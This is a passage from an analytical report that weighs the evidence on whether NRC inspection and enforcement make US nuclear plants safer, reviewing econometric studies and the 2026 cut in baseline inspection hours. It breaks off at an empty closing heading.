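The usual remedy is a comparison group. If the NRC cut inspection at only half of the fleet, researchers could compare the change there with the change at the other half. They would then have four counts, each with its own random error. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of the comparison is about 3.77/N, where N is the number of events expected in each half of the fleet before the cut. Detecting a 30 percent rise requires

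ln(1.3) = 2.8 × √(3.77/N), so N ≈ 430

Each half of the fleet has about 21.5 initiating events a year, so the study would need 20 years on each side instead of 4.7.

With so few events, failing to find a change is weak evidence that nothing changed. Hunter found no significant trend in precursors from 2015 to 2024 and took this as a sign that NRC oversight remained effective. But if precursors had increased by 30 percent from the first half of that decade to the second, comparing the two halves would have detected the increase only about one time in five.

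### The dispute over plant sales

Around 2000, when many states deregulated their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of US reactors to companies that sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014) tested this in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* by comparing the change at the sold reactors with the change at the others over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences.

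For example, if unsafe events fell from 100 to 50 at the sold reactors and from 100 to 70 at the rest, the estimated effect of the sales would be only the difference between 70 and 50, a reduction of 29 percent. This estimate assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales.

Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. Initiating events, fires, escalated enforcement actions (which cover the more serious violations) and workers' radiation exposure all fell relative to the reactors that utilities kept. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) wrote that the estimates were noisy because unsafe events are infrequent, but that the results held up in several versions of the analysis. Other economists had found that the sales raised electricity generation by 10 percentage points, so the sold reactors had fewer unsafe events even though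 they ran more.

Hausman's explanation was that an owner selling at market prices loses a lot of money when a reactor is shut down, and so has a strong reason to maintain it well. Utilities that could pass their costs on to customers had less to lose. This is plausible, but it also calls for caution about the outcome measures, because an owner who loses money at every scram will work hard to prevent scrams but may take less care of a backup generator that earns nothing. Hausman acknowledged that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that the study had to assume this risk rises and falls with the measured events.

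In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The estimated effect of the sales became much smaller and less statistically significant. When they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer significant.

Leaving out data makes an estimate less precise, so some loss of significance is expected. But the median sale was in 2001, so dropping two years still leaves most of the data from after a typical sale. More likely, the corrected effect was already borderline, or much of it came from those two years. Either way, the estimate would not justify confidence that the sales made plants safer. *Comment* (Hausman 2019), published in the same volume of the journal, responds to the criticisms.

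The dispute is about how much safety improved, if it did. The corrected estimates are not evidence that the sales made plants more dangerous, though they can't rule out a small increase in risk. Hausman's result is also not an argument for less inspection, because the NRC oversaw both groups of reactors throughout. Hausman warned that the benefit might disappear under a weaker regulator, because the owners' incentives depend partly on the regulator's power to shut down an unsafe plant.

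Inspection would usually be harder to study than the sales. The sales affected half the fleet, so the other half could serve as a comparison group, while changes to the baseline inspection programme generally reach every plant at about the same time. Scrams are also about half as common as they were in the early 2000s, by King's count, so a researcher now needs about twice as many years of data to observe the same number.

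## Whether inspection and enforcement change later plant performance

The available studies do not settle whether NRC inspections and penalties make plants run more safely afterwards. The main obstacle is reverse causation, which can make even effective inspection look useless or harmful.

### Why more inspection goes with more trouble

Suppose one plant would have 2 safety events a year and another would have 6 if the NRC inspected them equally. The NRC instead inspects the worse plant twice as much as the other, which cuts its events from 6 to 4.

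| | Inspection hours | Events with equal inspection | Actual events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant C | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Plant D | 4,000 | 6 | 4 |

A researcher who sees only the inspection hours and the actual events will find that plant D had twice the inspection and twice the events. Without the extra inspection, plant D would have had 6 events, 4 more than the other plant. The extra inspection prevented 2 of them, which still left plant D with 2 more. The comparison would favour inspection only if the extra hours had prevented more than 4 of the 6.

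The researcher could instead compare plants with similar past records. That would solve the problem if the NRC used only those records to decide where to inspect, but inspectors also follow up other signs of trouble. If they hear that maintenance is getting worse at plant D, they may spend more time there before the number of events rises. The extra inspection would then come before the rise and seem to cause it.

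This problem dates back to the start of the resident inspector programme. In 1979, GAO examined whether the NRC had assigned its first resident inspectors to problem sites. If it had, plants with residents would have looked worse from the start than plants without them. Those early years could provide an unusually fair comparison if the order in which plants received residents had nothing to do with performance.

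The length of extra oversight can cause the same difficulty. GAO found in 2006 that problems at plants had led to increased oversight for varying periods. A researcher who adds up the hours of oversight may partly be measuring how long each plant took to recover.

### Why plants improve after the NRC singles them out

Comparing a plant with its own past avoids the bias from differences between plants, but it creates a bias in the opposite direction. The NRC steps in after a bad year, which is often partly bad luck, so the next year will usually be better whatever the NRC does. This effect is called regression to the mean.

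Suppose 100 identical plants each average 3 events a year, with yearly counts that follow a Poisson distribution. In any one year, about 8 plants will have six or more events by chance, and those 8 will average 6.6. If the NRC sends extra inspectors to all 8 and the inspections have no effect, those plants will average 3 events the following year, a drop of 55 percent.

Real differences between plants reduce this effect without removing it. If half the plants average 2 events a year and the other half average 4, about 12 will have six or more in a given year. Their average will drop from 6.9 to 3.9 the next year, a fall of 44 percent, even if inspections have no effect.

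Measuring the effect of extra inspection requires comparing plants that received it with plants that had an equally bad year but did not. The NRC's thresholds could allow this comparison, because a plant whose scram rate is just high enough to trigger more oversight should closely resemble one whose rate is just below the threshold. A later difference between them would be fairly good evidence of an effect. But few plants come close to a threshold in any year, and those plants have a reason to keep their numbers just below it.

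### Past violations and later events

In the early 1990s the NRC paid for research into early signs of good and bad performance. In *Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants*, Nichols, Marcus and colleagues (1992) used public data on US commercial plants to predict events in 1987 and 1988. These events included scrams, safety system failures and safety system actuations, in which emergency equipment starts up. Possible predictors included each plant's earlier events, its owner's finances, its NRC rating and the number of major violations the NRC recorded there in 1985.

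For most kinds of event, they used Poisson regression, in which each one-unit increase in a predictor multiplies the expected number of events by a fixed factor. For example, if each extra major violation multiplied expected failures by 1.05, a plant with 10 more major violations than another would have about 1.63 times as many expected failures (1.05^10).

A plant's past performance was the most consistent predictor of its future performance. The other useful predictors varied by type of event. Nichols and colleagues highlighted major violations as a predictor of safety system actuations and failures, but not of scrams or significant events.

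The NRC can't use these models to learn whether recording a violation does any good, because violations may be related to later events in two opposite ways. A badly run plant tends to have many violations in 1985 and many failures in 1987. But if the NRC makes the plant fix what inspectors find, those fixes should prevent some failures. Suppose poor management raises failures at high-violation plants by 40 percent and the fixes lower them by 15 percent. Those plants will still have 19 percent more failures than others (1.4 × 0.85 = 1.19), so enforcement will look worthless even though it helped.

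Adjusting for past events, as Nichols and colleagues did in some models, removes part of this bias. It can't remove bias from differences in management that past events don't reflect, or from differences in how many violations inspectors detected. The owner's finances may matter too. In a separate analysis covering five years, the researchers found that profit growth and the owner's commitment to nuclear power were related to violations and reliability, though not linearly. A company under financial pressure might accumulate violations and neglect its equipment at the same time.

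The study is more useful for prediction, which was its purpose, but Nichols and colleagues warned that industry-wide patterns could not predict when an individual plant would have problems.

They also reviewed the NRC's in-depth evaluations of particular plants and visited seven sites to see how plants learn from problems. They divided the process into identifying a problem, diagnosing it, putting a solution in place and tracking the results. An inspector can identify a problem for a plant, but the plant has to do most of the rest. At Surry, for example, workers had asked for an investigation after the first filter fire, so an inspector who only pointed out the filter would have told the company nothing new.

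### Experienced inspectors and emergency training

In *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity* (2025), Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen used administrative data from US plants to estimate that doubling inspectors' experience raises plant staff's emergency training scores by 0.3 percentage points. They also found that the NRC disproportionately assigns less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices.

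The scores probably come from the NRC's indicator of performance in drills and exercises. A higher score would then mean that staff responded better. The estimate's direction also fits an earlier version of the paper, in which Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen reported that distant plants had more safety incidents and staff less trained for emergencies.

Distance is a promising basis for a comparison because a plant's location doesn't change with its performance. If distance largely determines which inspectors a plant gets, their assignment is less likely to be a response to poor performance. But remoteness could put off experienced operators and trainers as well as experienced inspectors. Distant plants would then have both newer inspectors and lower scores, even if inspectors had no influence on training.

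Following each plant as its inspectors changed would remove the effect of constant differences between plants, such as location. But if the NRC sent a veteran inspector because a plant's training was getting worse, experienced inspectors would still seem less useful than they are.

Strict checking probably doesn't explain the higher scores. If the scores are the drill indicator, plants calculate them and inspectors check them, so an experienced inspector who caught more inflated scores would lower the average. Coaching is a more plausible explanation, since an experienced inspector may notice weak spots in a drill and press the plant to practise them. Staff could improve at drills, however, without becoming much better at handling a real emergency.

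Amore and colleagues associated the 0.3-point effect with about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses across the industry, or nearly $13 million for each of about 95 reactors. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $1 million a day, so each reactor would have to avoid about 13 days of lost output a year. That is a lot to expect from such a small change in training scores. The dollar estimate is much less certain than the direction of the training effect, because it also depends on how closely training is linked to lost revenue.

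The NRC also can't use the estimate to determine how many inspectors it needs, because an agency could raise average experience by keeping its staff longer, without adding inspection hours.

### Whether fines deter violations

Penalties should be easier to study than inspections in one respect, because each has a date and an amount. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspections, Violations, and Penalties* (Long, Maurer and Burnham, 1992) assembled the data such a study would need. Long, Maurer and Burnham worked for the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a group at Syracuse University that compiles government enforcement records. Their database covers 130 reactors from 1975 to August 1989.

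The NRC kept records of inspections and violations in one computer file and many of its penalties in another. Further details of penalties existed only on paper, so TRAC staff typed them in and merged the records, linking each inspection to the areas examined, the violations found and any penalty that followed. Long and colleagues asked whether penalties had reduced later misconduct but did not test this in the volume, which they published as a guide to the data.

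A comparison of violations before and after each fine would be hard to interpret. The NRC fines plants after unusually serious lapses, so regression to the mean would produce an improvement even if fines had no effect. Inspectors might also watch a fined plant more closely and record more violations, which could make the fine look counterproductive. Scrams would be a better outcome to study.

The TRAC data might allow a comparison between NRC regions, because Long and colleagues tabulated the share of violations for which each region proposed a penalty. If one region fined plants more readily than another for similar violations, researchers could test whether plants in the stricter region had fewer scrams afterwards. A fair comparison would require the regions to be alike in other relevant ways, which is doubtful because they also differed in how they documented violations and perhaps in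 how well companies ran their plants.

Any comparison between plants could also miss part of the deterrent effect. A fine at one plant may lead the owners of all the others to take more care. If the plants that weren't fined also improve, the difference between them and the fined plant will understate the fine's effect.

The database would need some preparation because it includes reactors that were under construction or had shut down, and their violations have little to do with how an operating plant responds to a fine. The results would also apply mainly to the enforcement system of the 1970s and 1980s, which differed from today's.

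### Outages after Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led the NRC to inspect plants across the industry more closely, demand more detailed reports of unusual events, and call for better control rooms and more operator training. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which had more than 400 employees by 1985. The number of full-scale control-room simulators for training rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988.

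David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, examined whether plants ran more reliably afterwards. They followed 47 plants that had all entered commercial operation before 1976, and they recorded 5,349 periods of continuous running between 1976 and 1991. They counted unplanned outages, more than 70 percent of which began with a scram. Their figures imply the following rates:

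| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a run, in days | 26 | 33 | 53 |
| Unplanned outages per year of running | 10.2 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| – from equipment failure | 8.3 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| – from operator error | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| – from other causes | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Fewer equipment failures account for about 85 percent of the total fall in outages. Outages from operator error fell faster, by about three quarters, but there were few of them to begin with. Better-trained operators can therefore directly explain only a small part of the improvement, though better-trained maintenance workers could explain more.

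Average rates can mislead because the risk of an outage changes during a run. It is high in the first days after a restart, then settles, and rises again late in a long run. It also tends to be higher after a long outage for major repairs than after a short stop. To allow for this, David and colleagues used a Cox proportional hazards model, which has this form:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(α + xβ)

Here h(t) is the risk of an unplanned outage at time t, given that the reactor has run until then. All plants share h₀(t), the pattern of risk over a run. The features of the run, such as the time since refuelling, are x, and β is their weights. The important term is α, which has a separate value for each plant in each of the three periods. If a plant's α fell by 0.69 between two periods, its risk of an unplanned outage halved, because e^(−0.69) is about 0.5.

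About a third of the runs ended in a planned outage. David and colleagues treated those runs as incomplete observations, because the reactor might have had an unplanned outage if the operators had kept it running.

The average rates fell by similar amounts from the first period to the second and from the second to the third, but in the model most of the decline in risk came after 1985. The decline in the model was also concentrated at plants that had been at high risk before the accident. Most plants with moderate or low risk did not improve significantly.

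That pattern could be regression to the mean, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Plants averaged about 30 unplanned outages each in 1976–79. If such counts follow a Poisson distribution, chance typically shifts them by about 5.5, or 18 percent. A plant with twice the average rate was almost certainly worse than average, not just unlucky. But it could have had a temporary fault, such as an unreliable pump, that its owner would have fixed without pressure from the NRC.

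The study gives good evidence that unplanned outages became less common, but it can't separate the effect of the NRC's inspections from the effects of everything else that changed. The agency's new requirements, the industry's own inspections and the expansion of training affected all 47 plants in the same years. Owners had also seen an accident cost another company billions of dollars. By 1991, the staff at every plant had at least 15 years of experience running it.

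Scrams may also have fallen more than accident risk did, because the NRC and the industry institute both pressed plants specifically to reduce scrams, and plants can do that just by preventing false alarms.

The NRC's strongest sanction in this period was a long shutdown. In the late 1980s, its closer monitoring led to unprecedented closures of several years at plants it considered unsafe. A plant that is shut down can't have an outage, so these closures lowered the number of outages per calendar year whether or not the plants improved. The hazard model avoids that error by counting only the time a reactor was running. But if a plant came back in better condition after a long shutdown, the results would include that improvement, even though inspection was only one of the steps that led to it.

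### Longer licence reviews

Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, studied scrutiny before a reactor begins to operate. Reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable low-level safety events. A 1 percent longer review was associated with about 0.4 percent fewer events a month, after adjusting for the reactor's age, technical features, and the economic and political conditions while it operated.

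Operating licence reviews averaged 21 months for reactors licensed before a 1971 court ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and 46 months for those under review at the time. If events are proportional to review time raised to the power −0.4, an increase from 21 to 46 months corresponds to 27 percent fewer events, because (46/21)^(−0.4) ≈ 0.73.

The length of a review is an imperfect measure of scrutiny because some delays do nothing to make a reactor safer. After the Calvert Cliffs ruling required the government to prepare its own environmental impact statements, reactor licensing stopped for 18 months while officials adapted. Benson noted, however, that operating licence reviews continued to lengthen during the 1970s, so this temporary disruption can't explain the whole increase.

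Longer reviews could also be correlated with fewer events for reasons unrelated to the reviewers. The owner of a delayed reactor has more time to train staff and test equipment. But reviewers may also take longer over a weak application. Longer reviews would then tend to involve worse reactors, and the benefit of scrutiny would be larger than Benson's estimate.

State politics might help to separate these explanations. Benson found that reviews were about 9 percent longer when state participation in licensing was one standard deviation (a typical difference between cases) higher. If states intervened because of their politics and not because of a reactor's quality, the extra delay could serve as a rough test of scrutiny's effect. But a state that fought a reactor's licence may also have put pressure on its owner after it opened, which could have affected safety too.

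Benson acknowledged that the data and methods could not credibly establish causation. Even a firm result would mainly concern how the government reviews a design and an owner's preparations, and would not show how much a resident inspector contributes once the reactor is running.

### Correction, deterrence and diversion

Inspection could also do some harm by taking up time that plant staff could spend on maintenance. When Exelon contested the White finding at Clinton, two of the attachments alone ran to more than 900 pages. Such diversion would offset some of the benefit from correction and deterrence.

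Suppose a long team inspection prevents 1 event through the corrections it prompts and another 0.5 by making staff more careful, but causes 0.7 by distracting them. A study of total events would find a net reduction of 0.8. The NRC would need the separate figures to know whether to inspect less or just ask for less paperwork.

The three effects should appear in different places and at different times:

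| Effect | Where and when to look for it |
|---|---|
| Correction | Fewer faults in the equipment inspectors examined, after their visit |
| Deterrence | Fewer faults before a visit, or at plants that saw another owner penalised |
| Diversion | More faults in equipment that inspectors did not examine, during or soon after a long visit |

Benson, Nichols and colleagues, and David and colleagues all studied events at the plant level, so they could detect only the combined effect. Amore and colleagues could detect the result of coaching and correction in emergency training, but an experienced inspector might also waste less of the staff's time. The TRAC data could support a study of deterrence because they include penalty dates and records of plants that were not penalized.

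*The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance*, a French study by Bizet, Bonev and Leveque, tried to separate deterrence from changes in reporting. In 2006 France began to require a local commission at every nuclear power station to monitor it and inform people living nearby. The commissions have no explicit means of enforcing safety, according to Bizet's earlier version of the study. The study found that local monitoring made plants comply significantly better with the rules on reporting their own problems, but had little or no direct effect on safety.

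The method relies on the difference between events that are reported automatically and events that staff may choose not to report. Suppose a plant has 10 automatic events a year and 20 others, of which staff report half. The official total is 20. If monitoring leads staff to report three quarters of the others, the total rises to 25, although the plant is no less safe. If monitoring also made staff careful enough to prevent a tenth of all events, the total would be 22.5, still higher than the original 20. However, the automatic events would fall from 10 to 9, which would show the improvement.

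The researchers also had to deal with reverse causation, since a troubled plant may attract more monitoring. They used the number of Green party candidates to predict how closely people monitored each plant, according to Chabé-Ferret's (2017) *Comment on "Fostering nuclear safety through local monitoring"*, which discusses an early version of the study. This works if the number of candidates is related to safety only through monitoring. But a plant with a bad reputation could lead more people to stand for the Greens, which would bring reverse causation back.

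The French result suggests that more scrutiny can improve a plant's records without improving the plant. It is weaker evidence about deterrence by the NRC, because NRC inspectors can enter the plant every day and their findings can lead to fines or a shutdown.

### How well the studies support a causal claim

| Study | Main comparison | Support for a causal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bizet and colleagues | French plants with more and less local monitoring | Moderate for monitoring without enforcement powers, weak for NRC inspection |
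| Amore and colleagues | US plants with more and less experienced inspectors | Weak to moderate, and for emergency training only |
| David and colleagues | The same 47 plants before and after 1979 | Weak for inspection, though good evidence that outages fell |
| Benson | Reactors with longer and shorter licence reviews | Weak, and for licensing only |
| Nichols and colleagues | Plants with different past records | Very weak, because the aim was prediction |
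| Long and colleagues | None | None, but the data would allow a test |

Bizet and colleagues come first because they tried to deal with both reverse causation and changes in reporting. Their result and that of Amore and colleagues, who found a benefit from experienced inspectors, could both be right, though they may seem to conflict. An inspector who attends a drill can tell the plant's staff what went wrong and check later whether they have improved, whereas a local commission can publicise a problem but can't order anyone to fix it. Plants can also score better on drills without having fewer events.

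Researchers could combine the strengths of the two studies by testing whether US plants have fewer scrams when they have more experienced inspectors. If half the fleet had experienced inspectors and inexperience raised scrams by 30 percent, researchers would need roughly eight years of data, at about 50 scrams a year nationwide, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The NRC would also have to keep the assignments unrelated to how well the plants were already running, which it could do by choosing among suitable inspectors at random.

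## The fleet's record since 2000 and the 2026 cut in inspection

The NRC justified its 2026 cut in inspection mainly by the fleet's safety record. In SECY-26-0014, the February 2026 paper proposing the cut, King reported that US plants had improved greatly since 2000 on four measures, and recommended 38 percent fewer hours of baseline inspection. Plants probably have become safer, but King's data can't show how much inspection contributed, so they can't show whether plants will stay as safe with less of it.

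### What the trends measure

| Measure | Years compared | Change | What else could have contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident sequence precursors | 2000 to 2024 | Down about 60% | Backup equipment that lowers the calculated risk of the same failure |
| Scrams | 2000–2004 and 2020 onwards | Down about half | Work aimed only at preventing false alarms |
| Findings above Green | 2000–2014 and 2015 onwards | Down about 70% | New thresholds for security findings, and backup equipment |
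| Performance indicators outside Green | 2000–2014 and 2015–2024 | Down 86% | Efforts to stay just inside a threshold |

King attributed some of the fall in serious findings to the new security thresholds, and much of it to plant modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous. For example, suppose a generator failure would once have raised the chance of core damage by 2 in a million. If the plant has since bought portable equipment that would save the core in two cases out of three, the same failure adds only about 0.7 in a million. It no longer counts as a precursor, and a finding about it would probably be Green instead of White. The plant is safer, but its generators fail as often as before, so inspectors have just as many faults to find.

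The measures also overlap. Most of the precursors in 2024 came from findings rated above Green, so those two trends partly reflect the same findings. Of the four measures, scrams are the most independent, and they rose slightly in the last years of King's data.

Plant closures explain little of the improvement. Thirteen reactors have shut down since 2000 and four have started or restarted, but King found essentially the same trends per reactor. Closing the worst reactors could also have improved the average, but if those 13 had twice as many scrams as the others, losing them would have lowered the average number of scrams per reactor by only about 11 percent.

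King compared these trends with planned inspection hours, which had fallen by only about 7 percent since 2000. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, called this somewhat misleading, because hours had climbed to nearly 2,400 in 2007–2012 before falling. Hunter found no significant trend in precursors from 2015 to 2024, so most of the 60 percent fall probably came earlier, when hours were rising or near their peak. That timing is consistent with inspection having helped, but also with plants having fixed their easiest problems first.

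### What the commissioners approved

On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved most of King's plan but changed two team inspections. Staff had proposed abolishing the team that visited every two years to check how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems, and giving that work to resident inspectors. According to the NRC memorandum on the vote, the commissioners kept the team but cut it by two members, limited it to the plant's corrective action programme and scheduled its visits every three years. Staff had also proposed a new 175-hour engineering inspection every year, which the commissioners changed to every three years.

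In *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, Obadina and Siwy calculated how these two decisions affected annual hours. The last column below applies their figures to King's.

| Inspection area | Hours per site per year before | King's proposal | With the commissioners' two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety, including engineering | 1,145 | 797 | 680 |
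| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 149 |
| Problem resolution, indicators and event follow-up | 327 | 165 | 200 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 1,163 |

The total cut is therefore about 42 percent, although NRC's public summary, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, gives 38 percent. Engineering team inspections fell the most, from an average of 280 hours a year to about 58. In September, NRC's *Change Notice 26-038* (2026) adjusted the problem-resolution team's hours to fit a one-week visit, which may have changed the total slightly.

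Actual hours may fall by less than planned hours. King compares the old average workload with a new minimum, which inspectors can exceed. Under NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), inspectors may take extra samples if, for example, the equipment is especially important or the plant is performing badly.

The cut also falls more on visiting specialists than on the inspectors who work at the plant. Only 232 of the 773 hours King proposed to cut came from the resident inspectors' part of the programme, and King expected residents to spend the time they saved helping with specialist inspections and troubled plants. The cut may therefore only slightly weaken any deterrence from having an inspector on site. It puts the search for old design errors at greater risk, because that work often needs specialists.

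The revised programme began on 1 July 2026, as did a new security programme that the commissioners had approved in April. According to NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026), the agency also reorganised in June, and it lost 357 people and hired 72 between October 2025 and June 2026. Those figures cover the whole agency, not just inspectors, but the staff losses make it harder to attribute any later change in safety to the cut in hours.

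### Three explanations for the improvement

*Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014* supports the cut, arguing that the NRC could reduce oversight without compromising safety because performance had improved while inspection hours stayed about the same. Whether that conclusion follows depends on why performance improved.

Suppose inspectors at a hypothetical plant recorded 10 violations in 2000 and record 4 now. The owner may have improved the plant for its own reasons, and then there should still be about 4 violations after the cut. If inspection caused the whole improvement, in proportion to the hours spent, a 40 percent cut in hours would bring back 2.4 of the 6 violations it had prevented, for a total of 6.4. Or the plant may still have 10 violations, with inspectors missing more of them than before. After the cut they might record only 2 or 3, and the NRC could mistake this for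 further improvement.

There is good evidence that plants improved partly for reasons other than inspection. King credited better maintenance programmes, added safety equipment and the removal of weak points where a single failure could shut down the plant. Weaver also pointed to the portable equipment that plants installed after the 2011 Fukushima accident. David and colleagues found that unplanned outages had been falling since the 1970s, so the decline in scrams partly continues an older trend. But NRC requirements prompted some of these changes, including the post-Fukushima equipment, and inspectors checked whether plants carried them out.

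Inspection could also have improved safety while its hours stayed the same. If inspectors find old defects faster than new ones arise, the number left at a plant falls each year. King gave this some support, noting that engineering teams were returning to areas that earlier teams had covered and getting less from each visit. Having fewer hidden defects would justify some reduction in hours, since there would be less to find. But the number could rise again, because equipment ages and each modification can introduce a new error.

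Changes in detection may explain part of the fall in findings, but not the fall in scrams, because the scram count doesn't depend on inspectors. In 2025, security inspections produced 64 findings, 48 percent fewer than the year before. The NRC attributed this partly to its own shift towards a different style of inspection, so at least some of the drop may have little to do with security at the plants.

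The best argument for the cut holds whatever caused the improvement. The value of an extra hour of inspection depends on how many violations exist, how likely the hour is to reveal each one, and how much harm each would do. If plants now have half as many violations and each is half as dangerous, an hour spent finding and correcting them prevents a quarter as much harm as before. An agency with limited staff might reasonably use that hour elsewhere. But this argument supports a smaller programme without showing how many hours it should have, and it leaves out violations that plants avoid because they expect to be inspected.

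King acknowledged that it was "not possible to produce an exact correlation" between performance trends and the hours needed to assess plants. The paper nevertheless concluded that the cut would not compromise the NRC's effectiveness. That conclusion looks too confident given the drawbacks the paper itself lists. Without large teams examining a plant's design in depth, inspectors may miss some latent problems. Less inspection could delay the discovery of early signs of decline, and more freedom in choosing samples could make inspections less consistent between plants and regions.

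### Findings per hour as a guide to cutting

To decide where to cut, NRC staff calculated how many findings each inspection procedure produced per hour. They paid particular attention to procedures that consistently produced few findings. They also considered the risk attached to each area and surveyed inspectors. Fire protection, for example, was cut relatively little because fires account for a large share of the risk of core damage.

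A low ratio can have several causes, which call for different decisions. The three hypothetical procedures below take the same number of hours, and each produces one finding a year.

| Reason for the single finding | Violations without the inspection | Violations with it | Share found | Left uncorrected with the inspection | Left uncorrected without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants rarely break this rule | 2 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 2 |
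| Inspectors miss most violations | 10 | 10 | 10% | 9 | 10 |
| Inspection deters violations | 10 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 10 |

Dropping the first or second procedure would do little harm, but the NRC would do better to improve the second, because a better method might catch the nine violations it misses. Dropping the third would leave nine more violations at the plant. All three have the same findings per hour, so the NRC would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as a trial of a more thorough inspection.

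The ratio is also an average, and a cut usually removes only some of the hours. The 2026 changes lowered the range of fire protection samples from 16–24 to 12–20. If inspectors first examine the areas most likely to produce findings, the four samples they drop would have produced fewer findings than average, and the ratio would overstate what the NRC loses. If they examine areas in no particular order, the average is a better estimate.

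*Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026) argues that engineering inspections mostly produce very low-significance findings because they look for equipment that is close to failing rather than already failed. Their value appears when an accident begins and the equipment has to work. This is a sound objection to ranking inspections by the colour of their findings alone, although it doesn't establish how many such failures the inspections prevent. The new reporting threshold may remove many engineering findings from the count, which would make the comparison worse.

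The problem-resolution procedure produced 972 findings over ten years, more than any other procedure, so judging it by the number of findings would have favoured keeping it as it was. Staff instead emphasised that only 12 of the findings were White and that none of those 12 came from the biennial team inspection. They concluded that inspectors were more likely to find significant problems in their daily work and in follow-up of selected issues.

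Whether zero out of 12 is surprising depends on how many of the 972 findings the teams produced. If they produced 100, and their findings were as likely as any others to be White, the chance that all 12 White findings came from elsewhere would be 27 percent. If they produced 300, the chance would be about 1 percent, and the teams would be finding less serious problems.

Even then, the visits could be useful. Crowell objected that the teams exist to judge whether a plant's own system for finding and fixing problems works. A team that gets a plant to repair that system may prevent White findings elsewhere, which a count of the team's own findings would miss. *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014* supported keeping the team on the grounds that outsiders bring a fresh perspective. Both arguments are plausible, but neither commissioner cited a measurement of the benefit.

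The NRC had compared inspection procedures this way before. In 1979 it used about 350 procedures, called modules, to inspect plants during testing, startup and operation. *Allocation of NRC Inspection Effort to Risk-Related Activities in Nuclear Power Plants* (Lynch, Bradley and colleagues, 1980) estimated the hours each module took and compared the modules' "noncompliance detection rates", expressed as inspector-hours per recorded violation. Staff used the inverse of this ratio for the 2026 cut, and both versions have the same ambiguity.

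Lynch and colleagues were more cautious. They found no basis for fundamental change and recommended more inspection of operating plants, including more follow-up and more time for inspectors to explore their own concerns. Some inspection modules that checked whether plants were carrying out their programmes were done only every three years. They thought these inspections should happen as often as practicable, because a plant's staff and responsibilities can change a great deal in three years. The 2026 changes move two team inspections to the same three-year interval.

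The older study can't show whether that interval is too long. Lynch and colleagues lacked the data to rank plant features by their importance to safety, so they treated all features as equally important. They also had too little information on resident inspectors to draw firm conclusions about them. They based their advice on frequency on their judgement of how plants change, and did not estimate how many violations a longer gap would leave. Plants also improved greatly in the decades after the study.

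### The pandemic dip

The closest thing to a past test of reduced inspection is 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic kept inspectors away from plants and Green findings fell to their lowest level since 2000. King attributed the dip to the pandemic's effect on inspections, and the rise from 2021 to 2024 to recovery from it. If King is right, findings fell because inspectors recorded fewer violations, not because plants committed fewer.

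Self-revealed findings offer a rough check because an equipment failure can reveal a fault even when inspectors are at home. Suppose NRC-identified findings fell by 30 percent in a year and self-revealed findings fell by 10 percent. If the 10 percent reflected a real improvement at the plants, an analyst could attribute the remaining fall in NRC-identified findings, about 22 percent (0.7/0.9 = 0.78), to weaker detection. NRC-identified findings swung more than self-revealed findings around 2020, which supports King's explanation.

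But the 2020 figure probably partly reflects the decline in documentation that began in 2015. Plants also changed how they worked. If they postponed maintenance or brought in fewer contractors, workers would have had fewer chances to make the mistakes inspectors usually find. Remote inspection may also have reduced detection of some problems more than others, since an inspector can review a calculation from home but can't see a damaged pipe cover.

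The recovery is just as hard to interpret. If missed violations had built up in 2020, findings should have risen temporarily above their normal level. Inspectors would have cleared a backlog of easily found violations in a few inspections, but the rise lasted until 2024. This suggests that something else contributed, perhaps harder-to-find violations, worse plant performance, or new inspectors who had missed the 2015 training and documented more.

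Researchers could learn more by comparing plants. Inspectors' access probably varied with local infection rates and each company's rules, so some plants may have lost much more inspection than others. Researchers could measure inspectors' time on site with badge-reader records, which investigators used at Diablo Canyon. If findings fell most where inspectors' time fell most, and then rose most at the same plants, weaker detection would be a convincing explanation. The main remaining problem is that a plant with many infected staff might have lost inspectors and postponed maintenance at the same time.

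This comparison would be much better evidence about detection than about accidents. One year has too few scrams to rule out even a large increase in risk, and a defect that inspectors missed in 2020 might not cause a failure for years. Plants also expected inspectors to return, so the temporary absence may have weakened deterrence less than a permanent cut would.

The federal government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 interrupted inspections a second time. The NRC did not complete all its planned inspections that year, and *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports a Red rating for completion of the baseline programme. But the agency had already moved to minimum samples in July, and it changed the whole programme in 2026, which leaves little time to observe a return to normal.

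### What the 2028 review could show

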